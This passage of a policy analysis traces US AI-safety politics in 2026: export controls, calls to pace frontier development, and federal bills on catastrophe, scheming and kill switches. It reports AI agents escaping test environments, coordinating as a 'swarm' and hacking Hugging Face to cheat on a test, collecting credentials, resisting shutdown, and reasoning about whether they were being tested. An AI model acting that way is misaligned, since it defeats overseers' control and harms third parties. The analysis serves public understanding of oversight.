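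Controls could also give China a reason to negotiate, if the United States were willing to relax them in return for verified limits on training. Warren wants legislation, rather than talks between the Trump administration and China, to set export policy, and Schumer accused Trump of having "negotiated away our export controls". Writing the controls into law would protect them from a president who might trade them for soybean purchases, but it would also make them harder to trade for a pause. The ban on Blackwell-class chips could expire after 18 months, so an American president might regain some room to bargain in 2028.

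Inspectors checking a pause in AI development would need to know where large numbers of advanced chips were. Location tracking would help them find American chips but not Huawei's, so the more successfully export controls push Chinese developers toward Huawei, the less inspectors could learn from tracking. This matters little if China is unlikely to agree to a pause anyway, as Amodei expects, but it matters much more to anyone who thinks an agreement with China is the only way to slow AI development safely.

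## July to October 2026: escaped AI agents, extinction warnings and the reply that they are a hoax

Before the summer of 2026, people who warned about losing control of AI relied mostly on theory and laboratory tests. On July 21 OpenAI disclosed a real case in which its own models had left a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. By mid-September the heads of the leading AI companies had called for slower development, and President Trump had called the idea of AI destroying humanity a hoax.

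### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI was testing how well several models could find and exploit security flaws, with some of their usual safeguards turned off. It meant to keep them off the internet, but they got online, and in the second week of July they broke into Hugging Face to look for answers to the test. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion and announced it on July 16, four days before OpenAI traced it to its own models. In its first public account, OpenAI (2026) called the attack an "unprecedented cyber incident".

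OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published on August 26, gave a fuller account. The attackers were agents, AI models that carry out long tasks on their own. OpenAI had intended them to work separately, but they exchanged messages, divided up the work and sometimes called themselves a "swarm". A few declined to take part, writing that the hacking was unethical. One of the company's teams had seen unauthorized messages and internet access in late May, but the managers who dealt with a related security problem in early July did not know how significant that activity was.

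OpenAI described the incident as a "warning shot", because agents could now get around technical controls and take "dangerous actions that no human directed". The company's findings also support a less dramatic reading. The agents were trying to cheat on a test, although some went on to collect passwords and access for the group's use. OpenAI had not applied its monitoring system to these tests, and it estimates that the system's current version would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. In a letter to Sam Altman, Senator Josh Hawley called the company's conduct "reckless" and asked 16 questions about it (LaCasse, 2026, *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*).

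The incident that alarmed Washington hurt nobody and did little financial damage, so it fell far below the harm threshold in California's law. It mattered as evidence of what a more capable group of agents might do.

### Other escapes, and the first calls to slow down

OpenAI had described a separate escape the day before. An unreleased model had got out of its test environment and posted to GitHub, a code-sharing site, and OpenAI had paused the model, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026).

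Anthropic began reviewing its test records on July 23 and found three incidents in 141,006 test runs. The earliest was from April, and the company had missed it for about three months. In one case, its Mythos 5 model recognized that its next step would be an attack if its surroundings were real, then concluded that it was still in a simulation. These details come from a September 2 letter to Dario Amodei by Casar (2026), a Democratic congressman from Texas. Casar complained that Anthropic had not released its logs or fully answered most of his questions. He also doubted that the company would ever have caught the incidents on its own, and the timing supports him, since the review began two days after OpenAI's disclosure.

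OpenAI paused some training of models it planned to release, and its largest planned training run was still on hold in late August. Anthropic also stopped some training (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*).

On July 28 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". The signers included Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. They asked the U.S. government to help build tools for slowing AI development if that became necessary, according to Fortune (2026). Like the 2023 extinction statement, this one was easy to sign because it didn't commit anyone to slowing down yet.

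Altman said the Hugging Face attack was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally", and that developers might have to pace AI development to give society time to adapt. Leo Gao, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, compared the coming "intelligence explosion" to a "runaway nuclear chain reaction" and called for coordination to slow down. Both remarks appear in Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

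### One attack, several kinds of catastrophe

A cyberattack by an AI agent can worry people who otherwise disagree about AI. Nobody told the agents to attack Hugging Face, so the incident fits the loss-of-control meaning of catastrophe. A similar attack on a hospital network or a power grid could kill people, so it could also fit the mass-casualty meaning. New York State Assembly's *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026) made this connection on September 3, warning that if researchers can't stop models from "going rogue", "the essential systems that keep our society running are at risk". When Scott Wiener promoted SB 1047 two years earlier, he had mostly talked about people misusing AI.

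Amodei (2026) described an economic version in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, warning that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm might take over the entire internet using a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He thought the damage could reach "hundreds of billions of dollars", a figure that Anthropic had since dropped from its definition of catastrophic risk.

The national-defeat meaning also fits, but it can support either continued development or stricter rules. Software that breaks into well-defended systems is a weapon, and a government may want to have it before its rivals do. OpenAI warned that other people might soon use similar abilities deliberately, and argued that such models should help security teams find weaknesses first. The argument for stricter rules is that a company that can't contain its own models may also struggle to protect them from foreign spies.

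This breadth is politically useful, because even a legislator who dismisses extinction warnings can object to AI systems that have already hacked a company. But people who share that objection may disagree about remedies. Someone who sees the hack as negligence may want to let victims sue, while someone who sees it as the first sign of uncontrollable AI may want to stop training.

### Coxon resigns, and the companies call for a slowdown

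Jacob Coxon announced his resignation from Anthropic on Tuesday, September 8 (Huamani, 2026). He had worked on training the company's models. He wrote that AI companies would soon have superhuman systems able to "hack anything", transform whole fields overnight and gain power and resources of their own, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic researcher’s resignation sparks broad AI safety discussion* (2026). His warning gave people worried about security, jobs or control of AI a reason to pay attention.

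By the next day his post had more than 115 million views. He told Axios that he had nothing to gain from "juicing up Anthropic's valuation" because he had left the company two months before his shares would have vested (*Scoop*, 2026). This answered, at least in his case, the common charge that extinction warnings are a form of advertising. The conservative site The Daily Wire (2026) complained that "this random guy" had appeared on nearly every television station as an expert.

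Researchers had resigned with similar warnings before. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, asks why Coxon's spread so widely when others had not. The summer's incidents probably helped, because readers could now connect the warning to something that had happened. Coxon's personal sacrifice and the coming elections may also have helped. Because these factors coincided, nobody can say how much his choice of words contributed to its spread.

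On September 9 Chris Lehane, who runs OpenAI's global affairs, wrote that the company would lobby Congress for mandatory national safety requirements. It would also help build global standards, "even if that means slowing the advancement of model capabilities".

Amodei published his essay at 10 a.m. on Saturday, September 12, and leaders of the other big companies responded that day. Within an hour Elon Musk, who had not joined earlier calls for a slowdown, wrote that "Dario is right". Altman agreed at 12:30 p.m. In an interview released that day, he said OpenAI would not sell shares to the public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said at 7 p.m. that the essay's direction was correct. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) gives this timeline.

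**What pacing would involve**

Amodei thinks the pause proposed in 2023 made little sense, because researchers could not have learned much about controlling stronger models from the weak ones available then. He believes they can learn a lot from current models, and that an extra year or two of study could greatly reduce the danger. He was also worried because AI had begun to speed up the development of its successors, a process called recursive self-improvement.

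His plan has three steps:

1. Each leading company lets outside evaluators work inside it, with access like that of employees, to check whether it keeps its safety promises. Anthropic committed to this immediately.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to how fast AI may advance, with government help where antitrust law stands in the way.
3. Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, chiefly China.

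For the third step, Amodei ranked possible agreements by difficulty. The easiest would ban narrow and obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. Harder ones would require tests before release or set a "speed limit" on self-improving AI, and the hardest would slow AI development as a whole. He argued that going from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" would give up little strategic advantage (quoted in Huamani and Chan, 2026, *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*). He accepted that democracies could not slow down by more than their lead over China without falling behind.

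Altman said that pacing did not mean stopping and "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness". Eighteen months earlier, OpenAI had cited competition with China in every proposal it sent to the White House. Its leaders therefore changed their public argument more clearly than most legislators did.

Critics questioned the companies' motives and their right to set the pace. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepts that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but points out that Anthropic was winning that competition and preparing to sell shares to the public. He doesn't want the industry to police itself. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, objected to letting "a small group of commercially aligned companies" write the rules behind an antitrust waiver. David Sacks, the former White House adviser, dared Anthropic and OpenAI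 to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, their appeal was "just another bid for regulatory capture" or an "election-season psyop".

Sacks's test is only partly fair. Amodei wanted coordination because a company that slows down alone loses ground to its rivals. But a company can do some things alone, and Anthropic's first specific offer was small. A follow-up essay at the end of November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), proposed principles for legislation and listed voluntary steps. One was that Anthropic would wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making later models more capable.

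Anthropic called this offer "a first small step" and an experiment. The mathematician Olle Häggström had compared AI development to driving at 90 kilometers an hour in fog near an unseen cliff. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) says the offer amounts to slowing to 85. If AI took six more generations of models to reach a dangerous level, as he supposes, six such delays would total 12 weeks, far short of the year or two that Amodei had said would make a real difference.

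### Which legislators changed what they said

Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal offer the best comparison, because they argued for the same bill before and after the incidents. They introduced it in September 2025. Axios' *Hawley and Blumenthal unveil AI evaluation bill* (2025) reported that there was "still bipartisan appetite" for addressing AI's biggest risks, despite White House warnings about competition with China. In a statement published by Capitol Releases, Blumenthal said then that a federal body would look for "threats to infrastructure, labor markets, and civil liberties".

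On September 15, 2026, the two senators wrote to congressional leaders asking for a vote. They argued that "rogue AI agent swarms" had hacked public websites and systems, and had "removed lingering doubts" that agents could "wreak havoc on our cyber infrastructure". The senators had adopted the word "swarm", which the agents had used for themselves. They added that "industry-led evaluations are not enough". *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) quotes the letter's key passages, none of which mentions jobs or civil liberties. The senators had replaced a list of possible harms with a single harm that had already occurred.

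The bill had covered loss of control from the start, so only the emphasis changed, and the change did not lead to a vote. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported that no AI safety bill had a critical mass of support in mid-September. This is weak evidence about how much wording matters, because the House was about to leave for a six-week recess and Republican leaders opposed new restrictions. Still, a new argument and a real incident together did not overcome that opposition.

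Ted Cruz shifted further, at least in what he was willing to negotiate. In 2025 he had tried to stop states from regulating AI. By September 2026 he was working on an AI safety bill with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar and the Senate majority leader, John Thune. Gold (2026) writes in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* that Coxon's warning had "jolted awake" some lawmakers. Sources close to the negotiations told her outlet, Semafor, that Coxon's resignation was a large part of the motive. But aides told Roll Call that the bill built on one Thune and Klobuchar had moved through committee in the previous Congress. Coxon may have given the negotiations momentum, but he didn't start the senators' work on the subject.

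Bernie Sanders, whose staff report of October 2025 was about job losses, later also took up the danger of superintelligence. In September 2026 he was planning a bill to ban it and to pause AI development more broadly. He also invited colleagues from both parties to a closed briefing on AI's "extraordinary dangers" with Geoffrey Hinton, Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, and Ajeya Cotra, who had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack.

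Within days of OpenAI's disclosure, the Democrat Ted Lieu and the Republican Nathaniel Moran had a bill that would require a "kill switch" for advanced AI. Semafor noted that this could be hard to implement, because models have already been caught resisting shutdown. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed two laws setting up systems for independent assessment and auditing of AI, but neither required the shutdown powers he had vetoed in 2024.

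### "Hoax", "edge" and "self-regulate"

The answers to the warnings differed both about whether the danger was real and about who should deal with it.

| Who | View of the danger | Preferred response |
|---|---|---|
| Donald Trump, September 14 | A "hoax" | No new controls; the government already has enough power over the companies |
| Mike Johnson, September 15 | Overstated | Companies regulate themselves; no moratorium, because of China |
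| Thom Tillis, September 15 | Not a hoax | Industry writes the first rules, and Congress could then put some into law |
| Hawley and Blumenthal, September 15 | Already demonstrated | A federal program to test advanced AI |
| Bernie Sanders, September | "Extraordinary dangers" | A ban on superintelligence and a broader pause |

Trump compared the idea of AI "taking over the World, destroying Humanity" to the Russia investigation and his two impeachments. This invited Republicans to treat a technical question as a test of loyalty to him. In the same post he wrote that China's leader, Xi Jinping, would do nothing to stand in the way of AI, and complained that Google wanted to build a plant in Finland because American permits were too hard to get. He rejected the idea of catastrophe as loss of control over AI, but warned of losing to China and losing growth.

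He also posted that the only guardrail AI needed was "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". This is hard to reconcile with his first post, since a hoax would need no guardrail. His administration was also preparing a voluntary process for reviewing frontier models before wide release, and more than two dozen advocates from the left and right had asked it to publish the details. Trump had resisted binding rules before. In May he called off a planned executive order on AI hours before the signing ceremony because he didn't want anything to "get in the way" of the American lead, according to Fortune (2026).

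Johnson's argument has a gap. He said that Congress could not impose a moratorium without losing the country's edge to China, but also that if the companies "want to slow it down, they should". A six-month delay would set the United States back equally whether Congress or the companies chose it. Johnson could reply that companies can speed up again quickly if China catches up, whereas a law is slow to repeal. That is a reasonable case for flexible rules, but it doesn't explain why mandatory testing, for example, would give China the lead.

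Tillis objected to the word "hoax" and said the industry needed "a kind of Manhattan Project" to work out how to regulate itself, with consequences for companies that broke the resulting rules. He took the warnings seriously despite his known distrust of regulation. In 2025 he had been the only senator to vote to keep the ban on state AI laws. He was also retiring, which made it easier to contradict the president. Maria Cantwell, the Commerce Committee's senior Democrat, rejected the idea that "the industry can do what it wants" and asked for strong federal standards with independent testing.

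### Bannon and Sanders at the same event

Also on September 15, an event in Washington called the Pro-Human AI Assembly featured Sanders and Steve Bannon, Trump's former adviser. Its name could appeal equally to people worried about unemployment and people worried about extinction. Some of Trump's supporters fear that machines will replace people in many walks of life, according to The Standard's *As Trump cheerleads for AI some in MAGA world fret*. Amy Kremer, who leads a group called Humans First, said a ham sandwich sold on a street corner faced more regulation than AI.

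Appearing at the same event is weak evidence that people support the same policy. Bannon has no vote in Congress, and Sanders wanted to go much further than most Democrats. Representative Lori Trahan, who spoke there, described her bill with the Republican Jay Obernolte as "just the start". She wanted the Commerce Department to handle AI safety in public view, instead of leaving it "buried inside the national security apparatus". Hawley preferred the Energy Department, which runs the country's nuclear weapons laboratories.

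The next day's letter to Senate leaders is better evidence of an organized coalition. Its signers included Public Citizen on the left, the Institute for Family Studies on the right, Consumer Reports, and AI safety organizations. In the version published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), they cited "substantial catastrophic and plausibly existential risks to humanity", as well as national security and the future of American communities. They called for binding government standards, mandatory independent audits, and no override of stronger state laws. The signers could therefore agree on what the law should require as well as on the danger, although none of them had to win an election or a floor vote.

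### A hotline with China

Ten days later the administration agreed with China, its rival in the AI race, to hold a regular dialogue on the "risks and benefits" of AI. The White House announced the agreement late on September 25, after Xi's visit to Washington, and said the next meeting would take place by November. The two governments would also set up a channel for communicating about serious AI incidents, which some people compared to the Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow. Berkowitz (2026) notes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to tell the other.

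The channel is compatible with a race. During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union kept building missiles while maintaining a hotline meant to prevent accidents from starting a war. But the AI channel makes little sense unless AI can cause serious incidents that neither government wants, which was part of the summer's warnings. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had worked on the channel with Chinese officials days after the president's "hoax" post.

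The agreement did not become a joint safety program. At the start of October, The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reported that Trump had turned down such cooperation despite the progress at the summit. Johnson and others could therefore still argue that China would not slow down, but they could no longer say that its government refused to discuss the dangers.

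### The accord and the new name

On September 29, Trump announced a voluntary accord with six company leaders: Amodei, Musk, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. At the announcement, Vice President JD Vance praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

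For Tillis, an accord like this could have been a first step toward rules with consequences, but the administration treated it as an alternative to them. Companies that had asked for government involvement two weeks earlier could use it to cooperate with a president who opposed regulation. It could not meet the demand in the advocates' letter, where they had written that voluntary commitments reach "only as far as tech companies will allow them to".

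The same day, Trump ordered federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", or SI. He had told the United Nations that "artificial" made the technology sound fake. He then held an online poll, in which 65 percent of more than 50,000 votes favored "super intelligence" over "superior intelligence". The order covers letters, websites, reports and policy documents, but does not change existing rules or contracts (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*). It defines SI the same way federal law already defines AI. The president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had 60 days to draft a new definition for Congress.

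The order blurred the distinction between AI in general and AI far beyond human ability, which the debate about risk depends on. The administration's new term, "super intelligence", covers even a program that recommends films. Researchers and campaigners reserve "superintelligence" for AI far beyond human ability, and the Hawley–Blumenthal bill uses the word in much the same way. MacKenzie's *Sen. Hawley Introduces AI Oversight Legislation* says the bill asks for possible rules on "artificial superintelligence" as well as on AI, and MeriTalk described the bill's targets as systems that "may attain superintelligence".

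This could make some safety proposals harder to explain. When Sanders calls for a ban on superintelligence, he means systems that companies are trying to build, but a listener who has learned the official term might think he wants to ban chatbots and medical software too. In the text agreed with China, an "SI incident" could likewise be anything from a faulty customer service program to agents attacking a power grid. Officials who mean the older, narrower idea will have to spell it out, for example as "systems that exceed human abilities in most fields".

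The name might also undermine Trump's position. He had dismissed AI takeover as a hoax, then gave the technology a name that most people had encountered in warnings about takeover. The public may find it harder to believe that something called super intelligence is harmless, or it may get used to the phrase and stop finding it alarming. Trump's stated reasons for the name were about making the technology sound impressive, and nothing suggests that he chose it to make the warnings less persuasive.

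The order did not bind Congress, and the next day Hawley called for new regulation at a Senate subcommittee hearing, which put him at odds with much of his party (Roll Call, *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents*, 2026). He and the Democrat Chris Murphy wanted to make companies liable for hacking by their agents (Graham, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*, 2026). The hearing was titled "Rogue AI: Securing the Homeland Against AI Agent Attacks" (linked in LaCasse, *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability*).

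## October to December 2026: what the federal bills count as catastrophe, and who backs them

When Senator Hawley called for new rules at the end of September, many AI bills were already waiting in Congress. Eleven had cleared House committees over the summer, but none had reached the floor by September 17 (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). In the Senate, Republicans blocked attempts that month to fast-track two AI safety bills (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). One objection is normally enough to block such an attempt.

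In November, Democrats won majorities in both chambers of the next Congress. Bills that haven't passed expire before it convenes in January, so anyone who published a new text after the election was writing partly for those majorities.

On December 4, *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) picked out three serious proposals: the SAFE AI Act, the MONITOR Act and a revised FRONTIER Act. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, require evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. The table compares them with the earlier proposals.

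| Proposal | Harm it names, and the meaning | Main duty | Power to block a model | State laws | Sponsors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hawley–Blumenthal evaluation bill, September 2025 | "Adverse AI incidents" (mainly loss-of-control, with some of the others) | Submit advanced models to Energy Department tests | No release without taking part | No override | Hawley (R), Blumenthal (D) |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | More than 50 casualties or $1 billion in property damage (mass-casualty and loss-of-control) | Publish and follow a safety framework; yearly audit | Developer reviews its tests and decides on release | Overrides frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois | Three R, three D |
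| Lieu–Moran "kill switch" bill, July 2026 | "Catastrophic harm" (loss-of-control) | Be able to shut a model down | Homeland Security could order a shutdown in some emergencies | No override reported | Lieu (D), Moran (R) |
| Thune–Klobuchar effort, September 2026 | Unsafe models | A duty of care | Yes | Override | Thune (R), Cruz (R) and Klobuchar (D) negotiating |
| Anthropic's leaked draft, October 2026 | Imminent catastrophe, such as a cyberattack or biological weapon (mainly mass-casualty) | Outside evaluation | Only after proof in court | Overrides some | None |
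| SAFE AI Act draft, November and December 2026 | Threats to public safety, infrastructure and national security (mass-casualty and loss-of-control) | Meet federal standards and pass government tests | Commerce Secretary | Stronger state laws stand | Jacobs (D), Beyer (D), Maloy (R) |
| MONITOR Act, December 2026 | Loss of control and "existential threat", as its sponsor describes the danger | Get approval before release | A license | Stronger state laws stand | Schiff (D) |
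| Revised FRONTIER Act, by December 2026 | Dangerous advanced models | Independent evaluation, without binding safety standards | Commerce Department regulator | Stronger state laws stand | Trahan (D) |

Sponsors often bring up a Chinese lead in AI when they argue for their bills, but it is not among these harms. Introducing the July FRONTIER Act, Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, promised to "protect Americans from catastrophic risk" and keep the United States "the global leader in AI" (Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026)). He used the national-defeat meaning to argue for the bill, but the bill would not have required companies to prevent that defeat.

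### A federal version of California's definition

The July *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) kept the thresholds in California's SB 53 but widened the list of causes, adding cyber weapons to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear ones. The model's help doesn't have to be expert-level, only "assistance that is not publicly available". A $2 billion cyberattack in which a criminal gang directs the model at each step is not a catastrophe under California's law, but it could be under the federal bill if the gang couldn't have found the same help elsewhere.

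The reporting rules changed more. In California and New York, a developer usually has to report a stolen or escaped model only if someone gets hurt. The federal bill counts unauthorized access to a model's weights, and "loss of control", as critical safety incidents even if nobody gets hurt. It would cover Chinese spies copying the best American model, or a model copying itself to an outside server and doing nothing further. That should please both people worried about national defeat and those worried about loss of control.

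The bill's text is timestamped the morning of July 22, one day after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, so the sponsors had probably settled on this definition before they heard the news. They then used the news to promote the bill. Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, said a model's escape was "exactly the kind of incident that shouldn't stay behind closed doors", and that guardrails were needed "to stay ahead of our adversaries" (statement from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan). The bill's definitions don't explain what loss of control means, so a company could argue that a model which took one unauthorized step before engineers stopped it had never been out of control.

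The hardest clause to apply concerns how much risk is acceptable. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would license private evaluators to assess the largest developers, those with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. The evaluators would judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of both. Suppose a model would save 100,000 lives through medical research but has a 5 percent chance of helping someone kill a million people. The expected deaths come to 50,000, so the model would pass, though many people would reject that trade. If the possible loss is all of humanity, the result depends almost entirely on how likely that loss is. Evan Hubinger put the probability above 10 percent, while President Trump called the risk a hoax.

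The Under Secretary could also change which models the bill covers, but only by raising the thresholds. The bill tells the official to consider efficiency gains, which let developers build equally capable models with less computing power. Those gains are a reason to lower the threshold of 10^26 operations, but the Under Secretary could not do so, and increasingly dangerous models would fall outside the bill.

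### Hawley and Blumenthal's list of incidents

Hawley and Blumenthal's bill lists types of events, whereas FRONTIER uses numbers. An "adverse AI incident" can involve loss of control, weaponization by a foreign adversary, a threat to critical infrastructure, "scheming behavior", or a serious erosion of civil liberties or competition, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. Scheming means that an AI system pursues aims it hides from its developers. The bill's concerns also include "healthy labor and other markets", so the economic-loss meaning appears there too.

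A list of harms with no minimum death toll works well for loss of control, because a model caught deceiving its makers qualifies before it has harmed anyone. But the list covers more than any testing program could. The Energy Department would have 90 days to start its evaluations, some of them classified. Its laboratories can test whether a model schemes, but they can't measure how it will affect wages or civil liberties once millions of people use it.

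The bill's later instructions to the department are narrower than its definition. The department would have to give Congress a plan for permanent oversight, based on test results about weapons, self-replication, scheming, autonomous decisions and AI that automates its own development. That list does not mention jobs or civil liberties, according to the bill text on Congress.wiki. The tests concentrate on weapons and loss of control, but the broad definition helps Hawley and Blumenthal explain the bill to different audiences.

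ObjectSecurity, a security company, notes that the bill would bar a developer from deploying a covered model without meeting its obligations to the program, and would fine violators at least $1 million a day. SB 53's maximum is $1 million per violation. But the developer's obligation is to take part in the evaluation, and a bad result apparently would not keep a model off the market. The department would instead recommend standards, certification or licensing, leaving Congress to vote on the most contentious question later. Deferring that vote probably makes the bill easier for a Republican to sponsor.

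### A legal limit on how fast AI improves

The SAFE AI Act draft goes furthest toward pacing AI development. It would give new powers to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department office that tests AI models. Hashim and colleagues describe a clause that would let CAISI make companies set and follow limits on how quickly their models' capabilities grow, or on the resources used to develop them. CAISI could also require "specified levels of meaningful human oversight", which they read as a power to ban fully automated AI research.

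A limit on inputs might cap the computing power used to train a model. Inspectors could check compliance by looking at a company's chips and electricity use, but the cap would become less effective as methods improved. If developers learned in a year to get twice as much from the same computing power, a company could double the effective computing power behind its next model without exceeding its cap.

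A bound on capabilities would avoid that problem, since it applies to what models can do. It would need a measure that both regulators and companies trust. A company near the bound would have a reason to skip tests on which its model might do well, and many current systems can detect when someone is testing them. Developers often learn what a model can do only after training it, so a company could also exceed the bound by accident. CAISI would then need to decide whether the company could use the model at all.

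In his November essay, Dario Amodei proposed a simpler limit, a legally required wait before a company uses a new model to help build the next one, like Anthropic's own 14-day wait. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that Amodei wants the wait to last 60 to 90 days. Over the six model generations that Olle Häggström assumed, these waits would add 360 to 540 days, close to the extra year or two of study Amodei had hoped for. The real delay would be shorter, because companies could use the time for other work. Anthropic also said it would postpone the start of its next model's training by at least six weeks, from November to January.

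SAFE covers models that companies use only internally, which matters because the summer's escapes happened during companies' own tests. Government evaluators would work inside the companies. Developers would be liable for unintended actions that their models take against outsiders. Hugging Face could have used such a rule against OpenAI without showing that anyone had died.

The draft would allow, but not require, CAISI to limit the pace of development. CAISI answers to the president through the Commerce Secretary, so an administration that opposed limits could leave the power unused. Most provisions would take 18 months to come into force. If Congress passed the bill in March 2027, they would start in September 2028, two months before a presidential election. But the Commerce Secretary's emergency power to halt a model would begin almost immediately.

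The sponsors of the bill with the strongest measures against losing control of AI describe it in some of the least alarming language. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) quotes Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, saying that companies should "show they've done their homework" before wide release. Jacobs, a California Democrat, talks about models that "hack other companies' systems". None of the three sponsors mentions extinction or a slowdown. This may be because they want more Republicans to join Maloy.

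### Emergencies and the word "imminent"

Anthropic's draft would have let the government act only against imminent catastrophic risks, such as cyberattacks or biological weapons, according to Tech Times UK's *Anthropic's AI Bill* (2026). Politico published the draft on October 16, after the company circulated it privately in Congress. The Next Web reported that month, in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, that officials would have to prove the risk in court before blocking a model.

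Critics accused Anthropic of letting technology firms "dictate acceptable body counts", referring to a threshold of 50 people. This is a weak objection to Anthropic in particular, because California, New York and the July FRONTIER Act all use the same number. The requirement that harm be imminent is a bigger problem. A judge can recognize a plot to release a virus next week as imminent, but the best time to act on loss of control may be months before harm is imminent, when a model first deceives its developers and nobody can say when, or whether, it will do serious harm.

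FRONTIER's July text also uses "imminent", but defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk". A risk can be present long before any disaster, so this definition hardly restricts the government. Two bills could both provide for action against "imminent catastrophic risk" and give officials very different powers.

A bill from Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model, but only in certain emergencies. Lieu said the power was needed to prevent "catastrophic harm" (Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026)). Senator John Kennedy planned to introduce his own kill switch bill in mid-September. Like Hawley's bill and Bernie Sanders's planned ban on superintelligence, it had no date for a vote (Stanciuc's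 *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (2026)).

In October Brett Guthrie, the Republican chair of the House Energy and Commerce Committee, also backed a kill switch for models that "go rogue" (Hashim and Irwin, 2026, *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation*). Gavin Newsom vetoed a California bill that included a shutdown requirement in 2024, yet by late 2026 such requirements had more Republican supporters than licensing did. A kill switch burdens a company little until something goes badly wrong, so it is hard to use the race argument against it. But it could be used too late, since a model that has copied itself elsewhere may keep running after its developer shuts down the original.

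### The administration's own checks

The federal government had been testing some models before release since 2024, when OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give it early access. The Trump administration kept the testing office and renamed it CAISI in 2025, but put more effort into overriding state laws. According to *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026), the administration's attitude changed markedly after Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026. Mythos raised the prospect of people using AI for cyberattacks, a danger national security officials already understood.

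President Trump signed an executive order on AI safety and cybersecurity at the start of June, days before House members published a draft bill. Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) reported that the White House was still skeptical of strict requirements for companies. The White House developed a voluntary process for reviewing models, then signed the September accord with company leaders. In October it set up a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence.

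By early December the force had given frontier developers until December 31 to hire external safety auditors. Legislators in California and New York had removed compulsory audits from their bills because of industry opposition, but now an administration that opposed regulation wanted developers to hire auditors. Hashim and colleagues write that the MONITOR Act's licensing system would in effect formalize what the administration already does. If they are right, companies already wait for the government's approval before releasing their most capable models, though no act of Congress requires it.

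An informal system can move faster than legislation, as the deadline shows. It also depends on the companies wanting to keep the president's goodwill, and the president can change the terms or drop them. Outsiders can't easily check why officials approved a model. By contrast, the July FRONTIER Act would have required evaluators to have a license and prove their independence from the AI industry, and it would have let state attorneys general choose to receive some of the reports.

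The president's reviews also weaken one argument against the bills. Republicans who say that a review before release would let China win have to explain why the reviews by their own president would not. They could answer that he can waive a review when speed matters, but that answer supports a flexible law rather than no law.

### Why only some bills have Republican sponsors

Alarming language doesn't seem to determine whether a bill gets Republican support. Republicans have backed bills about scheming AI, rogue models and limits on automated research. Adam Schiff, the California Democrat behind the MONITOR Act, uses stronger words and has no Republican partner. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (Schiff, 2026), he wrote that he had heard about "the existential threat to humankind for years" and called rogue agents "science fiction come to life". That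 language may put Republicans off, but so may his bill's requirement for a license before every release, and one case isn't enough to separate the two effects.

Preemption is easier to test, because Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published successive versions of what began as one proposal:

- The June draft would have overridden state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years, while leaving alone laws on how people use AI (Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three year preemption of state laws* (2026)). Bullock called it the best federal framework so far but thought that its preemption would make it do more harm than good.
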